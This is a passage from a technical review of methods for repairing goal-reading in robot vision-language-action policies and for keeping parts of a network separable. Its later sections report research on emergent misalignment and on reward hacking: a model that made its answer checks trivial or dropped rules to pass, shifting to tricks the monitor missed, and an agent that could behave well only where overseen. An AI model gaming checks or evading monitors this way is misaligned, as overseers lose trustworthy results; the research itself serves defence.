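| with the added layer | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 27.40 |
| with GORS | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 30.54 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.59 | – |
| with the added layer | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.60 | – |

On Stable Diffusion 2, changing the text side worked about as well as fine-tuning the generator and harmed general image quality less. On version 1.4, the added layer scored slightly higher for colours than retraining all of CLIP, at 0.54 against 0.52. But its gain was less than half that of vectors fitted to single prompts. It is easier to find a good vector for one prompt than a change to the weights that works for all prompts.

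The test scores may overstate how much the repair helps, because the researchers chose their training images with the same kind of automatic score. When people compared images from version 1.4 with and without the layer, they preferred the repaired model in 51.9% of cases and the original in 34.6%, and rated the two equal in the rest.

FID got worse in both models for which Zarei and colleagues give a comparison, although the paper's summary describes the gains as coming without harm to FID. This happened even though they used the new layer only in the first steps of generation, when the layout of the image forms, and the original vectors for the remaining steps. FID is also an incomplete test of a repair, because it measures whether ordinary images still look realistic but not whether the generator still follows prompts about position or number.

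Other researchers have retrained the encoder's weights. *TextCraftor* (2024) has separate models rate the finished image, then passes the rating back through a frozen denoiser to adjust the CLIP text encoder. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) also changes only the text encoder, but trains it to match captions with images. Its best model gained 9% on average on one part of a test of whether captions with the same meaning score higher than a misleading one. An existing denoiser might misread the vectors from this improved encoder, whereas *TextCraftor* adjusts the encoder for the denoiser that will use it.

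These repairs don't prove that the encoder caused the original errors. *Noise Projection* (2025) traces the mismatch between prompts and images to the random noise from which generation starts. In training, each prompt is paired with its own range of noise, but in use the noise comes from the same range for every prompt. Miao, Poupart and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Method for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, kept the entire generator frozen and trained a small network to choose the starting noise for each prompt. This also made images fit their prompts better, especially when generation took few steps. As with facts in language models, these errors can be corrected in more than one part of the system.

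One could add the same kind of layer to GR00T N1.7 at the backbone's output. This would be harder in π0.5, which has no such boundary. The layer would also have to change the image vectors there, and a careless change could disrupt the movement because the action expert uses those vectors to navigate the scene.

### Freezing parts of a robot policy

Huang and colleagues measured how freezing different parts of a VLA affects its performance. They started from vision-language models that had never controlled a robot and trained them on recorded movements. Each model had two vision encoders: DINOv2, which is good at geometry, and SigLIP, which connects images with text. The table gives average success rates for MiniVLA-OFT on SimplerEnv and for VLA-Adapter on LIBERO. "Familiar" tasks are those used in training.

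| Part frozen | SimplerEnv, familiar | SimplerEnv, new | LIBERO, familiar | LIBERO, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 13.5% | 8.9% | 83.0% | 2.5% |
| both vision encoders | 20.0% | 15.0% | 92.0% | 2.3% |
| DINOv2 only | 30.5% | 33.6% | 89.0% | 3.0% |
| SigLIP only | 31.0% | 29.7% | 73.0% | 1.0% |
| early language layers | 0.0% | 2.2% | 91.0% | 4.5% |
| all language layers | 0.0% | 1.2% | 29.0% | 1.5% |
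| vision encoders and language layers | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.3% |

Freezing the language layers ruined the policy's performance on SimplerEnv and lowered it by 54 percentage points on the familiar LIBERO tasks. The language layers in these models evidently have to learn to prepare the movement as well as read the instruction, because the part that produces movements works from their output. Retraining them to correct a misread word would therefore change weights that help control the arm.

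Such a repair may still be possible. The language layers of a finished policy already support movement, so a small correction might leave that ability intact. The collapse also depends on the design, since NVIDIA trained GR00T N1 with its language component frozen. Even within this study, freezing the early language layers severely hurt performance on one benchmark but slightly improved it on the other, so there is no general rule about which layers are safe to freeze.

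Huang and colleagues then replaced freezing with a drift penalty that varies from layer to layer. For layer *k* of *n*, its strength is

λₖ = λmax · (1 − (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1))

which holds the first vision layers close to their original weights and leaves the last language layer free. The method pulls a layer back only when the current training step conflicts with staying near those weights. On SimplerEnv, it raised MiniVLA-OFT's success from 13.5% to 30.0% on familiar tasks and from 8.9% to 35.8% on new ones. A penalty of uniform strength reached 26.5% and 13.6%. But simply freezing DINOv2 did almost as well as the varying penalty, at 30.5% and 33.6%.

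On a real robot arm, with ten trials per task, the varying penalty raised average success from 40.0% to 72.5% on four familiar tasks and from 22.5% to 52.5% on four altered ones. The larger OpenVLA-OFT improved less. The schedule suits a model that has to learn movement from scratch. But a developer repairing a misread goal would probably want the weakest penalty on the layers that merge the words with the image, and a strong one on the later layers that prepare the movement.

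### Training selected attention heads

Another approach is to fine-tune selected attention heads in the backbone. Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025) introduced one such method, Robotic Steering, in *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*. They tested it on a real arm with π0 and π0.5, whose backbones each have 144 attention heads. To score a head, they took a moment from a demonstration, found the moments in other demonstrations where that head's activations were most similar, and averaged the actions recorded there. A head scored well if this average was close to the correct action. They then trained adapters on the 20 highest-scoring heads, using 20 demonstrations of the task.

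The table shows π0.5's success over 40 trials per task. Ordinary training here means adding adapters to all heads and training the image encoder and action expert.

| Task | Before training | Ordinary training | Robotic Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put marker in mug | 10% | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Press button hard | 0% | 90% | 85% |
| Pick up cube | 20% | 70% | 77.5% |
| Put cube in bowl | 0% | 65% | 80% |
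| Push cup to bowl | 0% | 20% | 27.5% |

The differences between the two trained versions are small for a sample of 40 trials, but Robotic Steering did better on four of the five tasks with π0.5 and on all five with π0. It trained about 75 million parameters instead of 1.78 billion. The policy learned new tasks while the main layers of its action expert stayed frozen, which is encouraging for a repair confined to the backbone.

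Mitra and colleagues did not keep the boundary entirely frozen, though. Besides the selected heads, they updated the backbone's feed-forward layers, its normalisation adapters, the layers that carry actions into and out of the action expert, and the small network that encodes the current refinement step for the expert. These extra changes could have helped the expert adapt to the changed backbone. On the marker task, training only the selected heads' queries, which determine what each head attends to, gave 10% success. Training the feed-forward layers as well raised it to 80%.

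Training more of the backbone did not improve results. With all 144 heads selected for training and the image encoder and action expert frozen, success on the marker task was 45%, below the 62.5% of ordinary training. Mitra and colleagues attribute the gap to the frozen parts. If they are right, freezing those parts lowers success, and choosing the right heads more than offset that loss.

The method for choosing heads also limits what the result shows about goals. A head scores well by grouping moments that call for similar movements, whether or not it responds to the instruction. To find heads that read the goal, one would keep the scene the same, change the instruction, and look for heads whose activations change in a way that predicts the new target.

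Mitra and colleagues tested one task outside the training set, picking up a mug. After training only on the marker task, π0.5 succeeded in 65% of trials with Robotic Steering and 42.5% with ordinary training. After training on two tasks, it succeeded in at most 20% with Robotic Steering and 0% with ordinary training. The comparison lacks the original policy's score, so it can't show whether either kind of training preserved an ability that π0.5 already had.

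### When training the action expert is not enough

Developers who improve a VLA by trial and error often freeze the backbone and train only the action expert, which is the reverse of a goal-reading repair. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this by default in *Z-1*. They first fine-tuned π0.5 on 1,199 recordings from the RoboCasa benchmark, then applied reinforcement learning to individual tasks. They also trained the backbone if a policy still made little progress, or if its failures suggested trouble locating objects or connecting them with the instruction.

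Average success over 24 tasks rose from 67.4% to 80.6%, but this gain also reflects other improvements to the training method. The clearest test of the backbone's role is turning on a stove. When Cao and colleagues trained only the action expert, success on this task improved little. When they trained the backbone too, success was higher throughout training and rose from 37.5% before reinforcement learning to 56.2% at the end. This fits the idea that an action expert cannot make up for a poor reading of the scene or the request. However, this is only one task, and joint training also had many more parameters to adjust. They did not train the backbone with the action expert frozen, so the gain may have required changes to both.

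Reinforcement learning has one attraction for repairing goals, which is that it needs no recordings of the right behaviour and no known-good instruction. It does need occasional successes. The method makes several attempts at a task and gives attempt *i* the weight

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

where *R*ᵢ is its reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If all the attempts fail, every *R*ᵢ equals μ and the policy learns nothing. Cao and colleagues usually used groups of eight. If attempts succeed independently at the rates that Jiang and colleagues measured for changed requests, 11.5% for π0.5 and 0.5% for GR00T N1.7, about 38% of π0.5's groups and 96% of GR00T's would contain no success. Training could slowly correct the first policy but would hardly begin to correct the second.

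Cao and colleagues trained each task separately and used no penalty for drifting from the original policy. A backbone trained this way to turn on the stove may have become worse at reading requests about the sink, and success rates on the stove task alone would not show this.

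## How can one show that a repair left everything else unchanged?

To find out whether a repair has harmed other requests, an engineer first has to decide what "unchanged" means. It can refer to at least three standards:

- few changed parameters: the repair altered only a small share of the network's weights
- identical outputs on fixed inputs: given the same images, instruction and random noise, the repaired network computes the same movements as the original
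- unchanged behaviour in use: when the robot carries out whole tasks, it succeeds as often as before

The number of parameters a repair changes shows little about its side effects. The ungated edit that Abbas and Seraj made to the action head changed 8,056 of about 3.35 billion parameters. The robot then failed in all 64 episodes, including five in which the unedited policy had succeeded. Their backbone edit changed 450 million parameters, and the robot still put a cube in a bowl in 16 of 16 episodes. The smaller edit did more damage because the policy uses the matrix it changed to produce every movement.

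An edit can change a network's outputs without changing the robot's success rate. When researchers raised one number that controls the gripper, commands to close it rose from 674 to 781 of 1,440 on recorded inputs. Yet over seven tasks, the robot succeeded in 117 of 240 episodes both with and without the edit.

Unchanged decisions on recorded inputs also do not ensure unchanged behaviour in use, because the robot will meet other inputs. The backbone edit preserved the policy's decision in all 28 recorded moments when the policy had been acting correctly on the cube-and-banana task. But it also doubled the robot's successes at picking up eyeglasses, a task that supplied none of those moments. The replays did not reveal this improvement, and they would not have revealed a harmful side effect either.

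### An exact guarantee for edited words

Edits to the embedding table allow a proof. Zhang, Wang and Lin write the policy in a form equivalent to

*a* = *F*(*s*, *E*[*I*(*g*)], *z*)

where *s* is what the robot sees, *I*(*g*) is the list of tokens in the instruction, *E*[*I*(*g*)] contains the embedding rows for those tokens, and *z* is the random noise from which the action expert starts. *F* stands for the rest of the network, which the edit leaves alone.

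Let *S* be the set of edited rows and *E*′ the edited table. If the instruction contains no token in *S*, the network looks up only unedited rows, so *E*′[*I*(*g*)] = *E*[*I*(*g*)]. It follows that

*F*(*s*, *E*′[*I*(*g*)], *z*) = *F*(*s*, *E*[*I*(*g*)], *z*)

The network receives the same inputs as before the repair, so it computes the same action. The proof holds for every scene and depends only on which rows the network reads, not on what the edited words mean.

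If the simulator is also deterministic, the guarantee extends to whole episodes, because the same first movement produces the same next image, and so on. The original and edited policies computed identical actions on 22 saved inputs, but the simulator was not fully deterministic. When it rendered the same starting scene twice, up to 16 colour values in the image differed by one step. Under two of the three edits, one episode went from failure to success although its instruction contained no edited token. The edit cannot have affected the policy's calculations in that episode, so a small difference in the simulation probably caused the change.

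The guarantee applies to tokens, which may be fragments of words, and to all the text that the network reads. In the copy of π0.5 that Zhang, Wang and Lin edited, this text was only the instruction. Other versions also read the robot's joint positions as text or generate a subtask first, and an edited token could occur in either. Many language models also use the embedding table to score possible output tokens. If a version that generates subtasks does this, an edited row could change the subtask even when the instruction contains no edited token.

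The proof does not cover future instructions that contain an edited word. For the 65-row edit, these made up 335 of the 765 test instructions, or 44%. The 18-row edit affected 216 instructions and the 20-row edit 125. Editing more rows leaves fewer instructions covered by the proof, though it didn't cause more failures here. The 65-row edit broke 4 of the 249 affected instructions that had worked before, while the two smaller edits broke 8 and 5. One of the 4 instructions broken by the 65-row edit was to put "both italian espresso makers" on the cooking surface. The researchers did not test which edited word caused the failure.

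Those tests used rewordings of familiar tasks, but a household may later need a distinction that the edit removed. The row for "cooker" is now the same as the row for "stove", so the policy cannot tell a request for the rice cooker from one for the "rice stove". The edit deliberately introduced the shared-vector error from the mug example, which does no harm as long as both words refer to the same thing.

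### When the same weights give different results

The backbone edit isn't guaranteed to leave everything else unchanged, because it acts on any input that resembles the ones used to build it. An engineer can measure its side effects in use only by running other tasks, and the results vary from run to run even with the same weights.

Abbas and Seraj ran the unedited policy twice on the task of putting a box of butter on a box of raisins. Both runs used the same 16 random seeds, which are meant to fix the starting conditions. The policy succeeded 14 times in the first run and 8 times in the second, failing on six seeds where it had succeeded before and improving on none. A standard test for paired results gives *p* = 0.031, so an edit made between the runs would have appeared to do statistically significant harm.

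About a third of paired outcomes changed in such reruns. Two runs of one edited policy had different outcomes in 28% of episodes, and reruns of unchanged weights in a companion study differed in 45% to 58%. After the one-value gripper edit, 36% of outcomes changed on the four tasks where the policy succeeded only some of the time. This is within the 28% to 58% range for runs with identical weights, so the edit may not have caused any of those changes.

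The researchers have not isolated the source of the variation. They suggest that the simulator's GPU calculations are not exactly repeatable, and that the policy magnifies small differences by carrying out several movements before processing a new observation. The noise also depends on the setup, and was far lower in the LIBERO tests of the word edits.

Noise limits how small a change an experiment can detect. Suppose an engineer runs *n* pairs of episodes, in which *b* failures become successes and *l* successes become failures. The estimated change in the success rate is (*b* − *l*)/*n*. If the edit has no effect, changes in both directions are equally likely, and the estimate has a standard deviation of √(*q*/*n*), where *q* is the share of pairs whose outcome changes. For a test with a 5% rate of false alarms, the smallest change that it will detect 80% of the time is about

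δ = (1.96 + 0.84) √(*q*/*n*)

With *q* = 0.3, the smallest detectable change is 27 percentage points for 32 pairs, 19 for 64, 14 for 128 and 10 for 256. Halving the detectable change takes four times as many pairs. Detecting a loss of 5 points would take about 940 pairs for each task.

Ignoring this noise can also lead an engineer to reject a harmless edit. The companion study accepted an edit only if it increased the number of successes and turned at most 2 successes into failures among 32 pairs. If 30% of outcomes change by chance, a harmless edit will appear to break about five episodes on average and will stay within the limit of two only about one time in eight. The study rejected one edit that had 16 successes, compared with 12 for the unedited policy, because four of those 12 had become failures.

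### What "no harm on 13 other tasks" can mean

Abbas and Seraj found no detectable harm from the backbone edit on 13 other tasks. They used 32 pairs of episodes for ten of the tasks and 16 for the other three. On five of the tasks the success rate could hardly fall, because the unedited policy never succeeded at four of them and succeeded in only 3 of 32 episodes at the fifth. The table shows the remaining eight. Its last column gives the 95% interval, a range of plausible changes in the success rate.

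| Task | Successes before | Successes after | 95% interval for the change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack three cubes | 14/32 | 19/32 | −6 to +38 |
| Build a block tower | 15/32 | 14/32 | −28 to +22 |
| Put mustard in left bin | 7/32 | 12/32 | −9 to +41 |
| Stack yellow block on red | 14/32 | 17/32 | −16 to +34 |
| Stack bowls | 19/32 | 21/32 | −16 to +28 |
| Put butter on raisin box | 14/16 | 10/16 | −50 to −6 |
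| Put cube in bowl | 16/16 | 16/16 | 0 to 0 |
| Put banana on plate | 16/16 | 16/16 | 0 to 0 |

The data are compatible with a loss of 28 points on the block tower. The interval for the butter task lies entirely below zero, but the unedited policy's score fell even further when it was rerun, so this comparison cannot separate the edit's effect from noise.

The intervals for the last two tasks have no width because no outcome changed. Zhang, Wang and Lin point out that such an interval describes the sample and doesn't prove that the true effect is zero. A policy that fails one time in six would still succeed in 16 out of 16 episodes about 5% of the time.

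Pooling all 13 tasks gives a more precise average. Total successes rose from 118 to 129 of 368, and the interval for the change in success rate is roughly −2 to +8 points, so a large average loss is unlikely. However, the average can obscure harm to a single task, because a loss of 25 points on one of the tasks with 32 episodes would lower the pooled rate by only about 2 points.

The result is therefore good evidence that the edit did not disable the policy's most reliable skills, but weak evidence against moderate harm to any one task. To support a stronger claim, an engineer would choose the largest acceptable loss in advance, test tasks that the robot usually completes, and run enough episodes for the interval to exclude that loss. Replaying recorded inputs can extend the test with little extra effort, since simulator noise doesn't affect the replays.

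### Protecting chosen inputs

An engineer can also try to prevent side effects when computing the edit, for example by adding preservation examples, which are inputs whose outputs should stay the same. In the formula for the backbone edit, this means adding rows to *K* and pairing each with a change of zero in *V*. Abbas and Seraj rebuilt the edit with 160 such rows, taken from the image regions of five other tasks. The rebuilt edit succeeded in 24 of 32 practice episodes, compared with 25 for the original, and both scored 10 of 16 on the butter task. They conclude that there was no real side effect to remove, in which case the experiment could not show whether preservation examples work.

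Preservation examples compete with the correction when their inputs resemble those of the failing request. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, give protection strict priority when editing facts in language models. In the notation of the robot edit, let *K*₀ hold the protected inputs as rows. The method finds a matrix *P* that removes every direction those inputs use, so that *K*₀*P* = 0, and replaces the edit Δ*W* with *P*Δ*W*. For any protected input *k*,

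*k*(*W* + *P*Δ*W*) = *kW* + (*kP*)Δ*W* = *kW*

The layer's output for *k* stays the same however large the edit is.

Projecting an edit away from protected inputs can increase its effect on inputs that nobody protected. Suppose the protected input is (1, 0) and the failing request produces (0.8, 0.6). The projection leaves only (0, 0.6) for the edit to act on. To add the full correction *v* to the failing request, the edit has to add *v*/0.6 for each unit of the second coordinate. An unprotected input of (0, 1) then receives 1.67*v*.

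The problem gets worse as the failing and protected inputs become more alike. π0.5's image vectors differed by only 2% to 4% between the two wordings of the cube-and-banana request. If two requests in the same scene produce inputs that similar, correcting one while protecting the other would need an edit at least 25 to 50 times as strong along the remaining direction. Nobody has tried this on a robot policy.

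The guarantee is also approximate in practice. Fang and colleagues estimate the protected inputs from a sample of about 100,000 facts. Together, these facts use nearly every direction to some extent, so the method treats the directions they use only weakly as free. After 2,000 edits to LLaMA3, the model preferred the new answer for 98.9% of the edited facts, but its score on neighbouring facts, which should not have changed, fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. MEMIT, a similar method without the projection, scored 51.6% on the neighbouring facts. These facts closely resemble the edited ones, so protecting a general sample may do little to preserve them.

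Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main editing scores but found limits when they went beyond the original tests. After 5,000 edits, all four models they tested preferred the new answer only about half the time. By 10,000 edits, GPT-J had recovered to 98% and Llama 3 8B to 69%, and the researchers could not determine why. Over the same 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1. It also became worse at distinguishing unsafe requests from harmless ones. On the newer Gemma 2, the method reached only 45% after 2,000 edits, possibly because a later normalisation step rescales the edit.

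Correcting a few robot instructions takes far fewer changes than this. The more relevant finding for such a repair is that the edited models wrote incoherent text even when their editing scores matched the published ones. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the edits or a bug in the code caused this. Either way, a test that only compares the probabilities of two answers would have missed the incoherence, much as replaying single decisions can miss a failure later in a robot's task.

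Zhang, Wang and Lin describe a robot edit that used a similar projection. Astra was trying to make FastWAM ignore the technical labels in its instructions, so it built a detector for the labels that responded as little as possible to the average text vectors of 24 unlabelled instructions and 32 paraphrases. But installing the detector required reusing existing parts of the network, which could still change how the policy handled ordinary instructions. Over 420 episodes without labels, total successes went from 291 to 293, but 14 failures had become successes and 12 successes had become failures. The edit also failed a separate check on paraphrases, and Astra withdrew it.

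When a developer repairs a network by training it instead of computing an edit, a penalty on changed predictions can limit side effects, but it can also stop the model from learning the repair. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) tested a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a model's predictions have moved from the original. The penalty reduced harmful side effects but prevented the model from learning tasks whose logic differed greatly from what it already knew. Repairing a misread instruction creates the same conflict, because the original policy gives the right action a low probability. A developer should therefore apply such a penalty to other requests but not to the one under repair. In the same experiments, mixing carefully selected safety examples into the training data worked better, reducing side effects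 while still letting the model learn.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Those defences address emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts. After they trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about other subjects. It gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

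In principle, the model could have learned to write insecure code and nothing else. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Soligo and colleagues showed in 2026 that the broad solution is easier to reach than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability. Zhang's team looked for a narrower solution by training a Qwen model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. No run produced a model that learned the advice equally well and behaved much better on other questions. The team tested only one model and one dataset, so they may have missed narrower solutions.

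Nadaf offers an explanation for the spread, based on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Before any harmful training, the model had internal directions that distinguished a reckless speaker from a careful one, and these were similar across four unrelated subjects. Blocking them in the activations throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions left the rate at 27.5%. But it also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so it did not separate the narrow behaviour from the broad one. Blocking the same directions in the weight updates had no effect, with rates of 26.6% and 26.7%, so restricting how weights change does not always restrict what a model learns to do.

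Researchers still disagree about how robust emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but this effect depended largely on the length of the responses. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers still dispute why the misalignment spreads, and that measured rates shift substantially with the judge or the threshold. In Nadaf's runs, insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%. If that difference is real, it reverses the original pattern.

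These findings bear only indirectly on repairing how a robot reads its goal. Training on harmful advice may change a model's behaviour more widely because it leads the model to adopt the character of someone who would give such advice. Recordings that teach a robot that "cooker" means the stove show correct behaviour and suggest no such character. Also, none of these experiments trained a robot policy.

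Examples of one behaviour can fit both a narrow rule and a broad one, and the broad one may be easier to learn. The backbone edit involved no training, but it may have had a similarly broad effect. If it strengthened a general tendency to keep holding objects, as Abbas and Seraj suspect, it could harm tasks in which the robot must let go early. Success at stacking bowls or picking up eyeglasses would not reveal this harm.

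The side effects of a repair may also depend on how well the model knew the original skill. In experiments with synthetic tasks, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained a model to misbehave on a task in one subject area. The misbehaviour spread further to other areas when the model had originally learned that task well. If robot policies behave similarly, correcting a phrase that the policy uses reliably elsewhere is riskier than correcting one it barely knows, so an engineer should test the well-learned phrase in many scenes.

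## Can a model be trained so that its goal reading stays separable?

The repairs described so far start from a trained network, in which training has already mixed reading the goal with acting on it. A developer who expects to need such repairs could try to keep the two separate during training. Most methods for this control which parts of the network learn from which errors, and their basic tool is the stop-gradient.

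A stop-gradient, written sg, leaves a value unchanged when the network computes its output, but makes the training algorithm treat that value as a constant when it works backwards:

sg(*x*) = *x*, but ∂sg(*x*)/∂*x* = 0

In a tiny network with one encoder weight θ and one policy weight *w*, the encoder outputs *z* = θ and the policy outputs *a* = *wz*. The right action is 1, and the loss is (*wz* − 1)². With θ = 2 and *w* = 1, the slope of the loss is 4 for *w* and 2 for θ, so training changes both weights. If the policy receives sg(*z*) instead of *z*, the action and the slope for *w* stay the same, but the slope for θ becomes zero. Training on this loss then adapts the policy to the encoder without changing the encoder. Unlike freezing the encoder, this lets the developer train it on a different loss.

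### Knowledge insulation

Driess and colleagues use a stop-gradient in a training method called knowledge insulation. Developers usually attach an action expert with random weights to a pretrained backbone. Corrections from the expert's loss pass through the expert's weights before reaching the backbone, so early in training they reflect an expert that has learned nothing. The researchers found that this made policies worse at following instructions, presumably because the corrections interfere with what the backbone learned in pretraining. For example, when they told π0 to put a spoon in a bin, it grasped a piece of rubbish. Another policy reused the backbone's weights to produce movements and added only small new layers. It followed instructions better than π0, which supports this explanation.

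Knowledge insulation puts a stop-gradient wherever the action expert reads the backbone's vectors. The backbone still has to learn about movement from somewhere, so it learns to predict the same recorded movements as tokens. A method called FAST produces these tokens by describing each joint's path as a sum of waves, rounding the result and compressing it. The total loss is

*L* = (error in predicted tokens) + α × (error in the expert's movements)

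The first term trains the backbone and the second trains the expert. The tokens are used only in training, and the finished robot uses the expert, which is faster. Computing both terms adds about 20% to the computation in each training step, but π0 needed 7.5 times as many steps to reach similar performance at clearing a table.

The backbone's need to learn from the tokens also explains why freezing it entirely gave 0%. Pretraining on web data never required the vision-language model to represent the information needed to control a robot arm, and a frozen model can't learn to do so. Driess and colleagues say blocking the expert's gradient makes sense only if the backbone also learns to predict actions.

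Their best evidence about instructions comes from real robots. In one task, a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen had to open a drawer and put the requested items inside. The insulated policy followed instructions better than π0 and better than a version without the stop-gradient, which had trouble choosing the right items. Each policy had only ten attempts per task. On DROID's tabletop tasks, the insulated policy scored 0.55 out of 1, π0 scored 0.49 and a token-only version scored 0.45, each with an uncertainty of 0.09, so these differences may be noise. In simulation, the insulated policy succeeded 95.6% of the time on LIBERO-Goal, where the image doesn't reveal the request, compared with 95.8% for π0 and 97.9% for OpenVLA-OFT. All three had trained on those tasks, so any advantage from insulation would be hard to see.

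Policies without the stop-gradient also followed instructions well when the researchers mixed ordinary questions and captions about images into the training. This extra data was particularly important for objects that the robot had never handled.

Other developers have since adopted the method. *LabVLA* (2026), which presents a policy for scientific laboratories, reports that training the backbone directly on the expert's loss made the backbone's vectors less reliable and weakened its grasp of instructions about rare instruments. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that π0.5 connects names with objects in view better than π0 does, which is consistent with that result. π0.5's developers trained its backbone on action tokens before adding the expert, although the two models differ in other ways as well.

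Driess and colleagues acknowledge that their policy's language following is "still far from perfect", probably because correlations in the training data sometimes lead it to ignore instructions. A stop-gradient cannot remove those correlations, because the backbone learns its action tokens from the same recordings.

### What insulation leaves connected

Insulation separates the backbone from the expert only in the backward pass. *FineART* (2026), which describes a two-armed robot policy, notes that insulation changes which parameters receive gradients but not what the model computes. The expert still learns to depend on whatever vectors the backbone produces, so it may respond badly if someone later corrects those vectors.

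The backbone of an insulated policy encodes the goal, but it has also learned to predict whole movements. It therefore contains a second, slower policy, and the same weights are used to read the request and plan the motion. Insulation separates two ways of producing movements, but the stop-gradient does not determine whether the backbone keeps its reading of the request separate from its planning.

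Insulation doesn't remove the freedom to choose the transformation *T* either. To give one part of a network a known job, the developer has to specify which training examples belong to that job.

### Routing each example to a chosen part

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by applying stop-gradients to some training examples and not others. For an activation *h*, the developer chooses a mask *m* for each example, and the network passes on

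*m* · *h* + (1 − *m*) · sg(*h*)

This always equals *h*, so the mask doesn't change the forward pass, but it multiplies the gradient by *m* in the backward pass. The example updates the weights that produced *h* as usual when *m* = 1, but doesn't update them through that activation when *m* = 0.

In a simple test, researchers trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. They let the digits 0 to 4 train only the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 only the last 16, and penalized unnecessary activity. They then trained a new decoder on the last 16 numbers alone. It could reconstruct 5 to 9, but gave nearly the same blurred output for every image of 0 to 4. Without this routing, an encoding trained on one set of digits also supported good reconstructions of the other, so the data alone did not produce the separation.

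Their experiment with an agent comes closer to the problem of misread goals. The agent moved on a 5 × 5 grid with a diamond and a ghost. An episode ended when it reached either one, or after 32 steps. The researchers wanted it to go to diamonds and avoid ghosts, but the training program could tell the two apart only on squares under oversight. The agent could see which squares were under oversight, so it could learn to behave well only there.

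Its policy network had three parts: a diamond module, a ghost module, and a gate that set how much each module contributed. All three received the whole grid as input. When the agent reached a square under oversight, only the matching module of the two learned from the episode, and the gate learned to give that module more weight. After other episodes, the whole network learned as usual. After training, the researchers switched the ghost module off.

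With 1% of squares under oversight, the agent using only its diamond module scored clearly above zero. With 5%, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much oversight. One of those methods penalized agents for reaching a ghost under oversight and rewarded them for reaching any other special square. Its agents learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to seek out nearby ghosts elsewhere. Another method discarded every episode without oversight, and its agents failed to learn at low levels of oversight however long they trained.

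Cloud and colleagues attribute the success with so few labels to an effect they call absorption. A few labelled episodes make the diamond module slightly useful for reaching diamonds. It then contributes to unlabelled episodes that end at a diamond, which reduces the error there and leaves the ghost module less to learn. They saw a similar effect in a language model with 303 million parameters when they routed only the word "California" to one coordinate of its internal vectors. Related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with that coordinate too.

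The method's results depend heavily on the choice of examples, region and mask, and routing more data lowered the performance that the researchers wanted to keep. In a model with 700 million parameters, they routed 20 words about virology to a set of neurons and then removed those neurons. The loss rose by 1.69 on virology text, but by 1.94 on ordinary text. A short period of retraining on ordinary text reduced the increase there to 0.03, while the loss on virology text stayed 0.18 higher even after retraining on two virology examples. The grid agent also succeeded only if the diamond module behaved sensibly alone, which the researchers say will not hold in general. They describe that setting as "simplistic" and "narrow".

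The grid agent had no stated goal to read, and its modules held two behaviours rather than an interpretation of a request. If the method were applied to a robot that relies on the scene, some recordings would be impossible to label. When the scene and the instruction point to the same object, the recording fits both ways of choosing it, so it can't be assigned to either module. Only recordings in which the two disagree could be labelled, and these could be made, for example, by giving several requests in the same scene. If absorption works for instructions as it did for diamonds, a few such recordings might be enough.

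### Newer forms of routing

Removing the virology neurons did so much damage because the rest of the network had never worked without them. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) addresses this during training with a variant that reserves some neurons and attention heads for a chosen subject. Labelled text on that subject updates only those parts. For text known to be about other subjects, the method switches the reserved parts off in the forward pass, so the other weights learn to work without them. Unlabelled text trains the whole network as usual.

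The researchers used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At any level of general knowledge, the model knew less biology than models trained on filtered data. Restoring the lost knowledge took about 92 million words or word fragments of biology text, compared with 13 million after a standard unlearning method. Separating biology slowed the learning of everything else by about 6%. In smaller models trained on English and Spanish stories, less Spanish leaked into the other weights as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. Those models are far smaller than a VLA's backbone, so the trend may not continue at that size.

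Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* that a developer can add such a partition to a pretrained model. Their target is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers didn't intend. They add two adapters to a frozen language model. When a monitor flags an attempt as a hack, only one adapter learns from it, and they delete that adapter after training.

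The researchers tested this on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, using an arithmetic puzzle in which the model also returns the program that checks its answer. The model could cheat by making the check trivial, removing one of the rules, or changing the problem, but the monitor detected only the first trick. Penalising flagged attempts taught the model to stop using that trick and instead remove a rule, which it did in about 26% of attempts. With routing, up to 38% of attempts used the first trick while both adapters were active. Deleting the flagged adapter then reduced cheating of every kind to nearly zero, and the model solved 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. The reduction depended on routing, since deleting an adapter after training without it left cheating at about 22%.

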